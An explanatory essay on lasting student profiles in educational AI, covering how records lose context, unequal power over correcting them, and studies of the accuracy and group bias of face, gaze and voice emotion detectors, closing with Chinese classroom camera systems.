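# Long-term student profiles in educational AI: lost context and unequal control

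## What a student profile is and how it loses context

A student profile is a lasting record that combines data about one student from several sources. Schools, companies or computer programs use it to judge, sort or teach that student. It may include marks and attendance, as well as where the student looks during a lesson or how many seconds she waits before answering a question on a screen. Schools have kept student files for more than a century, but teaching software and classroom sensors can now add to them by the minute, and databases can carry them from one institution to the next.

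Critics of such profiles have two main worries. One is decontextualisation, where data loses the circumstances that gave it meaning. This can happen when somebody records, summarises, moves or keeps the data. The other is power asymmetry, where one side can observe, judge and set terms while the other can hardly refuse or contest any of this. Supporters reply that a student without a continuous record has to prove herself again at every new school, and that a record which follows her can bring help sooner.

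### How a profile is built

A student profile starts with data collection. *The Structural Consequences of Big Data-Driven Education* (Zeide, 2017) describes teaching platforms that log which parts of a video a student watches, when she logs in and how she pauses before answering a question, along with time stamps, device identifiers and sometimes her location. Some campuses also use card readers to record gym visits and lunch purchases. *Who is Helping Whom* (Han, Coghlan and colleagues, 2025) reviews classroom systems that use cameras to detect head pose, gaze and facial expression.

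Raw signals of this sort mean little to a teacher, so software converts them into labels. An affect detector is software that assigns an emotional or attentional state to a student from face, voice, gaze or activity logs. It measures the angle of the head and the direction of the eyes, then uses these numbers to calculate a category such as "disengaged" or "struggling". Similar calculations on grades and attendance can produce an at-risk label, which marks on the student's record that a model predicts a bad outcome such as dropping out. Experiments can measure how often such labels are right.

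To link a label to everything else it knows about a student, a school needs an identifier that all its sources share. Hutt's *A Brief History of the Student Record* (2016) reports that Syracuse University began identifying students by their social security numbers in 1966, because a student's number was the same at every college. Many other American colleges soon followed.

A log of every click is too long for anyone to read, so the software summarizes it. Some dashboards show a "skill meter" for each concept. Others sort students into a few categories. One early-warning tool that Zeide mentions marks each student red, yellow or green for how likely they are to pass. The school or its supplier then stores the result, possibly indefinitely.

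Finally, a teacher may look at the dashboard and decide what to do, or, in more automated systems, the program decides. Zeide gives a simplified example in which a student needs three attempts at a practice problem. The program adds this to its learner model, the part of a teaching system that stores assumptions about a student and is used to adapt the teaching to her. It then looks up earlier students with the same pattern. Of those who watched a new video, 70% answered the next set of questions correctly, compared with 55% of those who reviewed old material, so the program plays the video. Both percentages describe other students, and the calculation doesn't account for why this student needed three attempts, which may be only that she misread the question twice.

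The finished profile therefore mixes different kinds of data. Following the legal scholar Simone van der Hof, Stoilova, Livingstone and Nandagiri (2020), in *Digital by Default*, distinguish data that people give, traces they leave through their activity, and data inferred from the other two. In a school, the address on the enrolment form is given, the log of clicks is a trace, and the label "disengaged" is inferred by the system. The difference matters most when an entry is wrong. A parent can spot a wrong address at once, but a wrong inference is harder to dispute because the family would need to know which signals the software used and how it weighed them.

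### From the paper file to the continuous profile

The wish for a complete student record dates back at least to 1911, when the US Commissioner of Education, E. E. Brown, called for a separate record of each pupil's whole schooling, even if the pupil changed schools. A study of school forms in the 1920s counted 1,515 different items of information, including 293 on medical examinations and 137 on family and home history. About half of the items appeared in only one district. Hutt observes that schools could collect all this information but had little ability to preserve, analyse or send it.

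Those limits protected students, mostly by accident. Paper was expensive to store, so most colleges set dates for destroying records they no longer valued. Transferring a file took work, and the student almost always had to initiate it, which gave her a chance at a fresh start. Some of the protection was deliberate. In the 1960s, writers on college administration warned registrars to keep disciplinary and academic records apart so that a "clean" transcript could go to the next school or employer. In 1970, a conference of the Russell Sage Foundation, an American research foundation, proposed sorting pupil records into three groups: the minimum a school needs to operate, verified information of clear importance, and potentially useful information that had not yet been verified. Personality test results and teachers' comments went into the unverified group. An inferred label such as "disengaged"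 seems to belong there too, but a dashboard can show it beside exam marks and make it look equally reliable.

Local rules could be even stricter. *Pupil Records Procedures*, from the Rutherford Board of Education in New Jersey, requires the author of any anecdotal note to sign and date it. Staff must also review each current pupil's record every year and delete data that no longer describe the pupil.

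Paper files also had serious faults. In the early nineteenth century, Yale and Harvard often tallied students' conduct daily and kept the tallies secret until graduation day. The Russell Sage group found that pupils and parents typically knew little about what their files contained, and that most school systems had no formal policy on whether police, courts or employers could see them. American students and parents gained a general legal right to inspect the files only in 1974, when Congress passed the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA).

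A traditional transcript has one entry per course, made at the end by a teacher who knew the student. A continuously updated profile also includes practice attempts. Teachers usually keep practice, final grading and the award of credentials somewhat separate, so that students can make mistakes in practice without later consequences. Zeide argues that data-driven platforms combine all three in one stream of data, which raises the stakes of every mistake. Institutions can also now collect and combine records without waiting for a student to request a transfer.

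### Contextual integrity

Some of these flows of information seem harmless and others do not. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a criterion for telling them apart, which is that a flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, says that sharing or gathering information is not wrong in itself. Privacy on this view differs from secrecy, and a school that passes on a student's record may still be fully respecting the student's privacy.

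Judging an information flow requires specifying five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves). *Privacy as Contextual Integrity in Online Proctoring Systems in Higher Education* (2023) gives the example of a university teacher (sender) who gives a student's (subject) grades (type) to the student's parents (recipient), on condition that the student has agreed in writing (transmission principle). Giving the same grades to an employer, or in exchange for payment, would be a different flow and would need its own justification.

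The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Examples include consent, notice, legal compulsion, confidence, sale and reciprocity. Nissenbaum uses reciprocity to distinguish a passer-by, who can be seen in return, from the person behind a camera, who can't. This is her answer to the common defence of cameras in public places, that anyone passing could have seen the same thing. Reciprocity also applies in a classroom, where a pupil can look back at a teacher who notices her staring out of the window, or explain.

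The theory also includes a procedure, which Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider describe in *Interactive Glossary*. The evaluator first compares the flow with the norms of its context. The flow may conform, it may breach a norm, or no norm may cover it. In the last two cases, the evaluator weighs the benefits, drawbacks and shifts in power among the people affected, then wider principles such as fairness and autonomy, and then the purposes of the context. A school's purposes include learning, which depends on pupils being willing to try things they may get wrong.

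One objection is that established norms do not deserve this privilege, since they may only reflect what suited the powerful. Nissenbaum concedes this possibility and hopes the evaluation will expose such norms. The history of the secret college tallies suggests the objection has force in education, where custom long favoured the institution.

Student profiles raise two further difficulties, one about inferences and one about bare signals. A company that properly holds a customer's shopping history may infer from it that she is pregnant. Nissenbaum denies that the norms for shopping data then automatically govern the information about her pregnancy. By the same reasoning, a school's right to record logins would not by itself entitle it to record a conclusion about a pupil's state of mind. But Nissenbaum admits that the theory's norms do not cover bare signals such as mouse clicks and coordinates,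 because these seem to mean nothing when a device captures them. A gaze coordinate looks like such a signal.

The other difficulty is secondary use, which means using a record for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. None of the five parameters covers purpose. Zeide reports that a university president tried to use predictive analytics to decide which first-year students to encourage to drop out, in order to improve the university's reported retention rates. Such a plan doesn't require any data to leave the university. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a parameter, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

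### Four ways to lose context

The losses are easier to follow with an invented student, Hanna, who is fifteen and good at mathematics. When she works on a hard problem, she looks away from the page, towards the window. Her classroom has a camera with an affect detector. In the spring term her grandfather has a stroke, and she looks after him before and after school while her mother works. She hands in homework late or not at all, and her mathematics grade falls from a B to a D. Hanna tells her form tutor the reason in confidence. By summer her grandfather has a paid carer, and in September Hanna starts at a new school.

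A student profile first loses context when the data is recorded. The camera records where Hanna's eyes point but not what she is thinking about, so the detector logs her as disengaged during some of her hardest work. This is a false alarm, meaning that the system reports a state or risk that is not there. Her teacher, standing at the next desk, would probably see that she is doing algebra in her head. Correcting the database later cannot recover this context, because no sensor recorded it.

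Summaries leave out information that somebody did record. The spring homework log shows that Hanna's late work began in a particular week in February, and an attentive reader might wonder what happened then. The term report shows only a D and an amber mark. Much of this loss is necessary to make records that strangers can use, and letter grades are easy to use elsewhere partly because they leave out so much. In the 1970s, some American colleges tried to avoid the loss with the "narrative transcript", which described what each student could do instead of listing courses and credits. Hutt recounts that the experiment had trouble spreading, largely because the receiving colleges could not translate the descriptions into their own standards.

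When a profile moves to another course or organisation, the people who could have filled its gaps are no longer involved. Hanna's form tutor reads her D together with what he knows about her, but her new school receives only the grade. Even a mark with no personal story behind it can mean something different to a new teacher, who may not know how demanding the old course was or how harshly the department graded. The problem is worse for practice data, because a pupil's wrong first attempts make sense as part of a lesson but look like a list of failures outside it.

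A profile entry can also become outdated. "Grade falling" was true at the end of the spring term, but two years later the same entry may no longer describe the student. Quartz's *How big data will haunt you forever* raises the case of an adult whose need for remedial classes is still on file decades later. Zeide compares such retention with the treatment of juvenile crimes and old bankruptcies, which American law allows people to leave behind. Zeide also borrows Andrew Tutt's word "revisability" for what classrooms offered when most of what happened in them was forgotten.

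In September, Hanna's new mathematics teacher opens the dashboard and sees low attention, a falling grade, repeated late work and an amber risk mark next to her name. The attention score comes from a misread habit. The other three all trace back to one term at home, and the risk mark only restates the grade and the late work. But the four entries seem to confirm one another, and the teacher, who has thirty pupils, has no reason to doubt them. She may put Hanna in a lower set, where the easier work gives Hanna less reason to look out of the window.

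### Why students can rarely correct the record

Hanna could in principle explain all this, but whether she gets the chance depends on her position in the school, which is weak for four reasons.

Schoolchildren have to attend, so they can't easily go elsewhere if they dislike the terms, as an adult usually can with a shop or an app. A Council of Europe expert report on children's data starts from the fact that schooling is compulsory and concludes that consent in schools is hardly ever free. University students choose to attend, but they too have little say over the systems a course requires. A research brief from the Future of Privacy Forum (2022) points to mandatory digital learning systems and to identity cards that track students' locations.

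The institution that observes Hanna also grades her. All grading involves some inequality, and few people would want pupils to mark themselves. Continuous observation extends that inequality because a pupil can no longer be sure which moments count. Software that monitors remote exams gives an idea of the effect. The disabled students in *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) experienced its flags for suspected cheating as a power over their grades and futures.

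Students also rarely see the record. Stoilova and her co-authors held focus groups with 169 pupils aged 11 to 16 in six British secondary schools. The pupils could list much of what their school held, such as photographs, attendance and even lunch choices, but realised when questioned further that they knew little about how the school used it or who else received it. They trusted the school and accepted that they could hardly challenge its decisions. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, found that when students in three Swiss schools raised ethics in their essays on AI and learning, they wrote about authorship but not privacy or data. This apparent lack of concern is weak evidence that the records do no harm. It suggests unfamiliarity more than indifference, because the essay question did not mention records and the British pupils grew more concerned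 as the conversation went on.

Lastly, Zeide writes that parents who may legally opt out of a classroom technology often feel that they cannot do so without putting their child at a social and academic disadvantage. The Council of Europe report describes the same pressure, with parents fearing that they will be the "difficult" parent and that their child will get a lower level of teaching or support. It recommends that schools offer an equally good alternative to anyone who objects, which would remove much of the disadvantage of refusing where schools can afford it.

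Better software would not fix most of this. Madaio, Blodgett and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond "Fairness"* that a model may perform equally well for every group of students even though nobody has asked whether the students wanted the prediction, or whom it might hurt even when it works correctly. 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity, notes that large suppliers of educational technology have far more bargaining power than a school, so the teacher who wants to correct Hanna's profile may also be unable to.

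### The case for continuity

The arguments for a continuous record are strong, and students have often made them. For most of the history that Hutt traces, students were as eager as schools to have their records shared, because they wanted earlier work to count. Without a usable record, a student who changes schools may have to retake placement tests or repeat a course she has passed. Reformers also hope to reduce separate testing. If a platform has already recorded from a student's daily work which skills she has mastered, she has less need to show them again in a high-stakes exam.

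A long record can also reveal a difficulty that a single teacher would miss. Zeide gives the example of a student whose poor chemistry grade stems from one algebraic concept taught the previous year. More chemistry practice would help her little, and a chemistry teacher who met her in September could easily take months to find out why. Quartz reported that in a programme using such software, pass rates rose from 64% to 75% between 2009 and 2011, and dropout halved. Those are before-and-after figures, so other changes in those years may account for part of the gain.

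In a collection from 5Rights Foundation, Mark Mon-Williams, Mai Elshehaly and Kuldeep Sohal argue that several British institutions each held part of the information about children who later died, and that combining the datasets might have prevented some of those deaths. Nobody can test this argument directly because it concerns past cases, but it is a serious reason to be wary of assuming that every barrier between records protects children. The same reasoning applies to milder needs. A pupil who has extra time in exams or a weekly session with a speech therapist should not have to wait a term at each new school while staff work out again why that support is needed.

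Hanna would also benefit from continuity if her profile included a two-line note about her grandfather, which would let the new teacher read the D correctly and perhaps offer catch-up work. But the note would also put his illness and the family's arrangements into a database that the new school, and possibly its software supplier, could read. Hanna told one tutor in confidence, so both the recipient and the transmission principle would change. Leaving the note out would protect her confidence but leave the grade unexplained. The school could ask Hanna which she prefers and show her the entry before sending anything.

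## Experiments on what faces, voices and gaze reveal about a student

### How an affect detector is made

To build an affect detector, researchers collect short samples of student behaviour and label each one with what the student was feeling. A computer program then searches for patterns that link the samples to the labels. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity* (Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps for detectors of boredom, confusion, frustration and engaged concentration. The four detectors use the activity log of MATHia, an American program for learning mathematics, and need no camera or microphone. Developers who start from faces, voices or gaze follow much the same procedure.

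The labels came from trained observers in middle school classrooms in a small city in the north-eastern United States, who watched 163 students one at a time and noted which state each seemed to be in. For each observation, the researchers computed 157 numbers, called features, from the preceding 20 seconds of the log, with some earlier activity for context. The features included the number of errors and attempts, and changes in the level of hints. The researchers trained the detectors on three quarters of the students and tested them on the remaining quarter, then rotated the groups until every student had been in the test group once.

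They evaluated each detector by its AUC (area under the curve). For a confusion detector, this is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment of confusion than to a randomly chosen moment without confusion. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has 1. The four detectors had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74.

Detectors of mind wandering, or thinking about something unrelated to the task, can score much lower when tested on people who were not in the training data. Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues (2026) retested such detectors in *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings*. One Chinese dataset contained recordings of brain activity from 14 people watching teaching videos. Its original researchers put data from the same people into both the training set and the test set, and reported an AUC of 0.88. When Bodonhelyi and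 colleagues kept the people in the two sets separate, the highest AUC they reached was 0.59. The lower figure is the relevant one for a school, which would use a detector on students the developer never recorded.

A teacher can't judge from the AUC how far to trust a mark on the dashboard. That depends on the detector's hit rate (the share of real confusion it marks), its false alarm rate (the share of moments without confusion it marks anyway), and how common confusion is. If students are rarely confused, even a low false alarm rate can produce more wrong marks than right ones.

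The labels are themselves uncertain. An observer can't see whether a student's mind is wandering, so researchers usually ask her, either by interrupting her with a question or by having her press a key whenever she notices her thoughts drifting. Frequent interruptions disturb the learning, and key presses miss every lapse she fails to notice. Bodonhelyi and colleagues write that no known bodily signal identifies mind wandering with certainty, so a developer can't avoid the problem by choosing a better sensor. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about emotions in general. Every label rests on somebody's judgement, and a detector's reported accuracy measures its agreement with that judgement.

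### Faces

Software can locate points on a face in camera images, such as the corners of the mouth, and estimate which muscles have contracted. It often uses the numbered movements of the Facial Action Coding System, in which movement 6 raises the cheeks and movement 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* traces the inference from movement to emotion back to Charles Darwin, who argued that emotional expressions are innate. Later psychologists proposed a small set of basic emotions, each with its own recognisable expression, and took movements 6 and 12 together as a sign of happiness.

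Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for this idea, focusing on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They asked how often people make the expected face when they feel the emotion (reliability) and how rarely they make it when they don't (specificity). These correspond to a detector's hit rate and false alarm rate.

A pooled analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants measured reliability, or how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion. The average was 19%, with a range from 15% to 25% for individual emotions. This was better than chance for most emotions but too weak to support a diagnosis. There wasn't enough data to pool specificity, because most studies don't report how often the face appears without the emotion, but individual studies suggest that it can be low. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and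 25 of 119 gave the full smile that psychologists associate with real happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted this smile better than reported happiness did.

Barrett and colleagues think facial movements have meaning, but that this meaning varies with the situation much more than the theory of basic emotions allows. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), software may detect facial movements but not their psychological meaning. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports a similar result for people who are skilled at showing emotion. Actors posed for photographs in response to written scenarios, and their faces varied too much within each emotion for a viewer to infer the emotion with confidence.

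A developer could reply that schools want to know about confusion and attention, not fear or disgust, and that a program trained on thousands of examples might find subtler patterns than a stereotypical scowl. Several recent tests are relevant to this argument.

The most favourable result comes from *ConfusionBench* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which cut recordings of people learning online into two-second clips. Two experts in facial expression checked the clips for signs of confusion, such as lowered brows with tightened eyelids. The researchers then gave two general-purpose AI models 224 clips with confusion and 226 without. Google's Gemini 3 Flash classified 80% of the clips correctly. Its published scores imply that it labelled 89% of the confused clips as confused, but also 29% of the others. The smaller open model Qwen3-VL-4B mislabelled only about 15% of the clips without confusion,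 but it found only 53% of the confused ones.

The test was easier than a classroom in two respects. The researchers had used Gemini itself to pick the candidate clips, so most of the confused clips were ones Gemini had already marked as confused. Most of the clips without confusion came from a group that showed none of the listed signs. The labels also record only whether people looked confused, since the experts judged visible signs and nobody asked the people in the clips whether they were confused.

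Half of the clips showed confusion, far more than a teacher would usually see. Nasiar and colleagues' observers recorded confusion in 13% of their observations. If Gemini kept its hit rate and false alarm rate from the clips in a class with that much confusion, only about 31% of its "confused" labels would be correct.

Dong and colleagues also tested Gemini on ten five-minute videos. The annotators marked 101 spells of confusion and Gemini marked 201, partly because it split long spells into pieces. In one video, the scores imply that the annotators treated all five minutes as a single spell, while Gemini marked 22 short ones that together covered about a third of the time. For that video, a dashboard based on Gemini's output would show too many spells of confusion and too little total time.

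Results from photographs are also mixed. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared 20 AI models on standard collections of labelled faces, and only four were right more than 60% of the time. Most recognised happiness in over 80% of cases, but nearly all failed on contempt. On the harder collections, even the best models were right only about 50% of the time.

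Mind wandering is harder to detect than confusion, probably because it may not show on the face. Bodonhelyi and colleagues retested face video from three earlier studies, and most AUCs fell between 0.52 and 0.60. In one of these studies, 94 people read a text on a computer in a laboratory. The best detector found 88% of the lapses that readers reported, but only 44% of the samples it flagged were reported lapses. Readers had reported mind wandering in about 37% of the samples, so flagging every sample would have been nearly as precise.

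Detection improved when the researchers used video from just after a lapse instead of just before it was reported. In the German study, the AUC rose to 0.79. The researchers suggest that students visibly return to the task, for instance by rereading what they missed. However, the comparison samples came from before the questions, so the program may partly have learned what a face looks like after an interruption.

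Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, compared people's facial expressions with the emotions they reported. Twenty adults aged 22 to 90 held unscripted conversations with a humanoid robot in a laboratory. They tended to keep serious, concentrated faces even when they reported positive emotions, which the researchers call a "poker face" effect. The participants were not students, and each had only two conversations of about five minutes, but a teacher would expect the same serious face from a pupil who is enjoying a difficult problem.

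### Gaze

An eye tracker measures where the eyes point, how long they rest there and how often they blink. Laboratory eye trackers use special cameras, while webcam software takes the same measurements less precisely. Jaiyeola, Wong and colleagues used a webcam program called WebGazer in *Using Webcam-Based Eye Tracking during a Learning Task to Understand Neurodivergence*. WebGazer finds the eyes in the webcam picture and converts each eye region into a list of numbers. A statistical model uses these numbers to estimate where on the screen the user is looking, and adjusts itself as the user clicks and moves the mouse.

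The measurement often fails before anyone interprets it. Jaiyeola and colleagues recorded 354 adults who each read 40 paragraphs online. After they removed poor recordings and missing values, 9,964 of the 14,160 paragraph readings were left. A researcher can drop 30% of the data and report the rest, but a school that keeps a continuous profile has to decide what to enter for the missing minutes. If it enters "off task", a student with a poor webcam will look inattentive.

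Even a precise gaze coordinate only suggests attention. Hanna, the pupil in the earlier example, looks out of the window when she thinks hard, and another pupil may look at every line of a page while planning her weekend. Across groups of students, though, gaze does seem to be related to attention. In *Through the Student's Lens* (Xue, Davidesco and colleagues, 2026), 15 college students each wore eye-tracking glasses in two ordinary classes. They reported mind wandering about 28% of the times the researchers asked. In the minute before such a report, their eyes rested longer on each point and they blinked less. Students who reported more mind wandering also tended to do worse on a short quiz afterwards.

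These are average differences in a small preliminary study, but a profile requires a correct decision about one student at one moment. The group's earlier poster, Xue, Davidesco and colleagues' *Detecting mind wandering in real classrooms using eye-tracking and machine learning* (2026), lists predictive models as future work. Bodonhelyi and colleagues' retest suggests that building them may be difficult, with AUCs ranging from 0.46 to 0.68 across five gaze datasets. The highest came from a laboratory device that recorded the eyes 1,000 times a second. Data collected at home gave between 0.46 and 0.62, so the worst of these detectors did no better than guessing.

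Gaze records can also be used to guess things unrelated to attention. Jaiyeola and colleagues tested whether a model could tell from their readers' eye movements who was neurodivergent, a term that covers conditions such as autism, dyslexia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). About half of the readers had described themselves as neurodivergent. The model reached an AUC of 0.60, and its agreement with the readers' own descriptions was only slightly better than chance. The researchers want to adapt teaching to different readers and warn against using the results to diagnose or single out anyone. But a school that stored the same gaze coordinates to monitor attention could still use them to make such a guess, and at this accuracy the guess would often be wrong.

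### Voices

Speech emotion recognition software uses the pitch, loudness and timing of a recorded voice to estimate how pleasant and how intense the speaker's feeling is, or to assign it a named emotion. Many systems also transcribe the speech and analyse the words. A high, fast voice may suggest anxiety, but it could equally come from excitement or from a student trying to be heard over her group.

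There is much less evidence on students' voices than on their faces. Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, asked 12 teenagers and 12 adults over 55 to act out four emotions in Danish and English, while a program scored their voices. They found no significant differences between the age groups or the languages, although the program had some trouble with high-intensity emotions. This is mildly encouraging for developers, since most such programs learn from English speech. But a study with 12 people per group would detect only large differences. The participants were also acting, and Barrett and colleagues found that posed faces match the expected expressions better than spontaneous ones. The same may well be true of voices.

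*CO-VADA* (2025) summarises studies in which programs that convert speech into text made more errors with children's voices than with adults'. The programs also did worse on some accents and on the speech of people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech slow or slurred. Any emotion detector that relies on the transcribed words will therefore start with a less accurate transcript for these students, although this doesn't prove that it will also get the emotion wrong.

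Accent can affect tone as well as words. *MetaPal* (Shao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a speaking tutor for international students, notes that people often carry the melody of their first language into a new one, which can make them sound emotionally flat. A detector that treats a flat tone as boredom would then wrongly label these speakers as bored.

### Unequal errors between groups

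A detector can work well for some students and badly for others, and an average score may not show this. To check for such differences, Nasiar and colleagues had to know which groups their students belonged to. They asked students to answer the question "Who am I?" twenty times, rather than relying on school records, and sorted the answers into categories. Some categories were familiar, such as gender and nationality, while others concerned how students saw themselves as learners.

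The confusion detector had an AUC of 0.72 for students who described themselves as boys and 0.62 for those who described themselves as girls. For students from one West African country, which the researchers don't name, the AUC was 0.55, hardly better than guessing, compared with 0.66 for students who gave another racial or national identity. On another measure, however, the frustration detector worked better for girls than for boys.

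Self-image mattered at least as much as gender or nationality. The boredom detector scored 0.74 for students who described themselves neutrally, for example as "a student", but only 0.56 for those who called themselves good students or good at mathematics. One possible explanation, which the study didn't test, is that a confident student who is bored keeps answering correctly, so her log contains little sign of boredom.

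The groups were very small. 13 students had described themselves as boys, 21 as girls and 18 as West African, and most students had mentioned neither gender nor nationality. The researchers ran many comparisons and describe the differences as signals for further study, not definitive evidence of bias. An AUC also doesn't show whether the errors for a group are false alarms or missed confusion. A false alarm may bring a student unneeded attention or placement in a lower set, while a missed case leaves a confused student without help.

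Two other studies, cited by Nasiar and colleagues, make it less likely that these gaps are all accidental. Ashwin and Biswas (2024) found that face-based detectors misclassified students with darker skin more often. The detectors in Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2014) did not carry over between more urban and less urban schools.

Students with disabilities are sometimes missing from the tests. For two of their gaze datasets, Bodonhelyi and colleagues left out the neurodivergent participants to keep the results comparable. That makes sense when comparing methods, but these scores don't cover students with ADHD, whose attention a school might especially want to monitor.

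### The case for more sensors and more context

Developers know that a single signal is ambiguous, so they usually combine several sensors, which can correct one another, and also give the software more information about the situation. This fits Barrett and colleagues' view that the meaning of a face depends on its context.

Some results support using more than the face to detect attention and feelings. In a German laboratory study, researchers recorded the faces, eyes, heart activity and skin of 66 people watching an hour-long lecture. They scored their detectors from 0 to 100 on how well each found mind wandering without raising false alarms. Detectors using only faces scored 53 and those using only gaze scored 50, while those using all the sensors scored 64. *ViBED-Net* (Gothwal, Banaerjee and Biswas, 2025) similarly reports that a detector of student engagement improved when it used the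 whole video frame as well as the face. In Dragut and colleagues' experiment, an AI model that analysed the participants' words matched their reported feelings much better than the face software did.

The gains have not always held up. When Bodonhelyi and colleagues retested the German data with a different way of dividing participants into training and test groups, the advantage disappeared. With all the sensors, their best detector scored 47 on a related measure, while faces alone had scored 61. They think the different test method may explain the contrast and call for more datasets of this kind. *ViBED-Net* was tested on DAiSEE, the video collection from which Dong and colleagues took their clips. Dong and colleagues criticise DAiSEE's labels as noisy, so a model that matches those labels more closely may not be more accurate about the students. Words are a promising source, but a pupil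 working silently through a problem doesn't say any.

*Context Matters* (Abdelkawy, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of context to judge students' engagement in real lectures. A wall-mounted camera, similar to those some Chinese schools have installed, filmed 11 college students during three half-hour engineering lectures. Every three seconds, an AI model identified what each student was doing, such as writing, listening or using a phone. A language model then received two minutes of these actions, along with what most of the other students were doing, and classified the student as engaged or disengaged. Using this context is plausible because a student who turns to her neighbour during a lecture is probably distracted, but during a group discussion she is doing what the teacher asked.

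Education and psychology experts had labelled 400 of the two-minute clips as engaged and 55 as disengaged. With information about the other students, the system wrongly flagged 7% of the engaged clips as disengaged, down from 11%, which would spare some students an undeserved label. But it also found fewer of the disengaged clips, 53% instead of 62%. Its F1, a combined score for finding disengagement, rose only from 51% to 52%.

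Unlike most of the other detectors, the system was tested on a new class, and it carried over. With eight different students, another instructor and another course, its false alarm rate stayed at 7%, and it found 65% of the disengaged clips. A version that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the actions had a false alarm rate of 11% in the original lectures and 38% in the new class, so a school could not have predicted the second figure from the first.

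Extra context of this kind can't prevent some errors. Even when people labelled every action by hand, the best language model missed 31% of the disengaged clips. Some of these students were doodling on a tablet, which the system recorded as writing, and others were daydreaming while sitting as if they were listening. Comparing a student with her classmates can also cause new errors. In the researchers' example, the system marks a student as disengaged when she types continuously while the others take no notes. It might do the same to a student who types because she can't write by hand, or who needs fuller notes because English is her second language.

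*MetaPal* treats culture as part of the context. It combines face, voice and words, and adjusts its thresholds using published scores for the culture of each student's country. In one trial, a student said "Thank you for your help" with a flat expression. The system treated this as a mismatch, and its animated tutor explained that people in Western culture smile when they thank someone. The student found this useful, and such advice may be useful in a course on manners abroad. In a student profile, the same adjustment would replace one assumption about how people express themselves with an average for the student's country. Shao and colleagues describe the recognition as accurate but give no accuracy figures, and they report the number of participants only as "limited".

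### Why longer recording does not correct a biased detector

Averaging marks over a year of lessons cancels out some kinds of error but not others, as an invented example shows. This matters because a school might accept that individual marks are often wrong and still trust the long-term average.

Mira and Tom are in the same class, and each is confused 10% of the time. The class has a detector that marks 70% of all confusion. When Mira isn't confused, the detector still marks her as confused 20% of the time. For Tom the figure is 35%, because his brows sit low and his eyes narrow when his face is at rest. The share of time that each profile records as confused is the sum of the correct marks and the false alarms:

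| | Correct marks | False alarms | Profile shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 10% × 70% = 7% | 90% × 20% = 18% | 25% |
| Tom | 10% × 70% = 7% | 90% × 35% = 31.5% | 38.5% |

After 20 independent observations, chance typically moves each figure by about ten percentage points, and Mira's profile could easily look worse than Tom's. After 2,000 observations, chance moves the figures by only about one point, and the profiles settle at 25% and 38.5%, however long the recording continues. More data reduces the random error that comes from which moments the camera happened to catch, but not systematic error, which pushes in the same direction every time. A longer record may even do harm by making the gap between Mira and Tom look like a well-established fact.

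The effect is large enough to change decisions. Suppose the school offers extra help to anyone whose profile shows more than 30% confusion. Tom would qualify even if he were never confused, because false alarms alone would put his profile at 35%. Mira would qualify only if she were confused more than 20% of the time, which is twice her actual rate.

The profiles would still be useful for following changes within one student. If Mira's figure rose from 25% to 35% while her false alarm rate stayed the same, she would really be confused more often. The problem is comparing students with each other, which a dashboard with a common threshold encourages.

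A statistician could also correct the profiles if she knew each student's own false alarm rate, but a class average wouldn't be enough. If she used 27.5%, the midpoint between Tom's and Mira's rates, the standard correction would put Tom's confusion at 26% and Mira's at about minus 6%, which is impossible. Personal rates would give the right answer of 10% for both. Developers have begun to build such personal models, and Bodonhelyi and colleagues cite a study in which personal models improved the detection of mind wandering. To find Tom's rate, however, the school would need to know when he was really confused, most simply by asking him at intervals during lessons. It would have to ask again whenever a new seat, new glasses or different lighting changed how his face appears to the camera.

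## Classroom cameras and student digital records in China

Chinese schools began to try such software on whole classes in late 2017. That July, the State Council, China's highest government body, had published a plan for the country to lead the world in artificial intelligence by 2030. The plan had a section on "intelligent education", and technology companies hurried to offer schools products that fitted it. *Camera Above the Classroom*, a long article from the English-language Chinese news site Sixth Tone, reports on how two of these products were used in schools during the winter of 2018 to 2019.

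### Two camera systems

Hanwang Education launched the Class Care System (CCS) in December 2017 and piloted it in seven schools. A camera above the blackboard photographs the whole class once a second. Software on a server then recognises each pupil's face and labels the pupil as listening, answering questions, writing, interacting with other students, or sleeping. It uses these labels to compute a weekly score for each pupil. Teachers and parents can see this score in a mobile app, along with how many minutes the pupil spent concentrating, sleeping or talking.

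The software needs reference pictures to tell pupils apart. At Niulanshan First Secondary School in Beijing, pupils sat in the music room and looked at four numbers on the blackboard for 15 seconds each, then changed seats and did it again. Schools repeat this every couple of months because teenagers' faces change quickly.

Hikvision, the world's largest manufacturer of video surveillance equipment, supplied a similar system to Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School in eastern China. It scans the class every 30 seconds and distinguishes six behaviours (reading, writing, listening, standing up, raising a hand and lying on the desk). It also classifies expressions as neutral, happy, sad, disappointed, angry, scared or surprised. A screen on the classroom wall shows each pupil's score, and another in the hallway lets the whole school compare the classes' attention levels.

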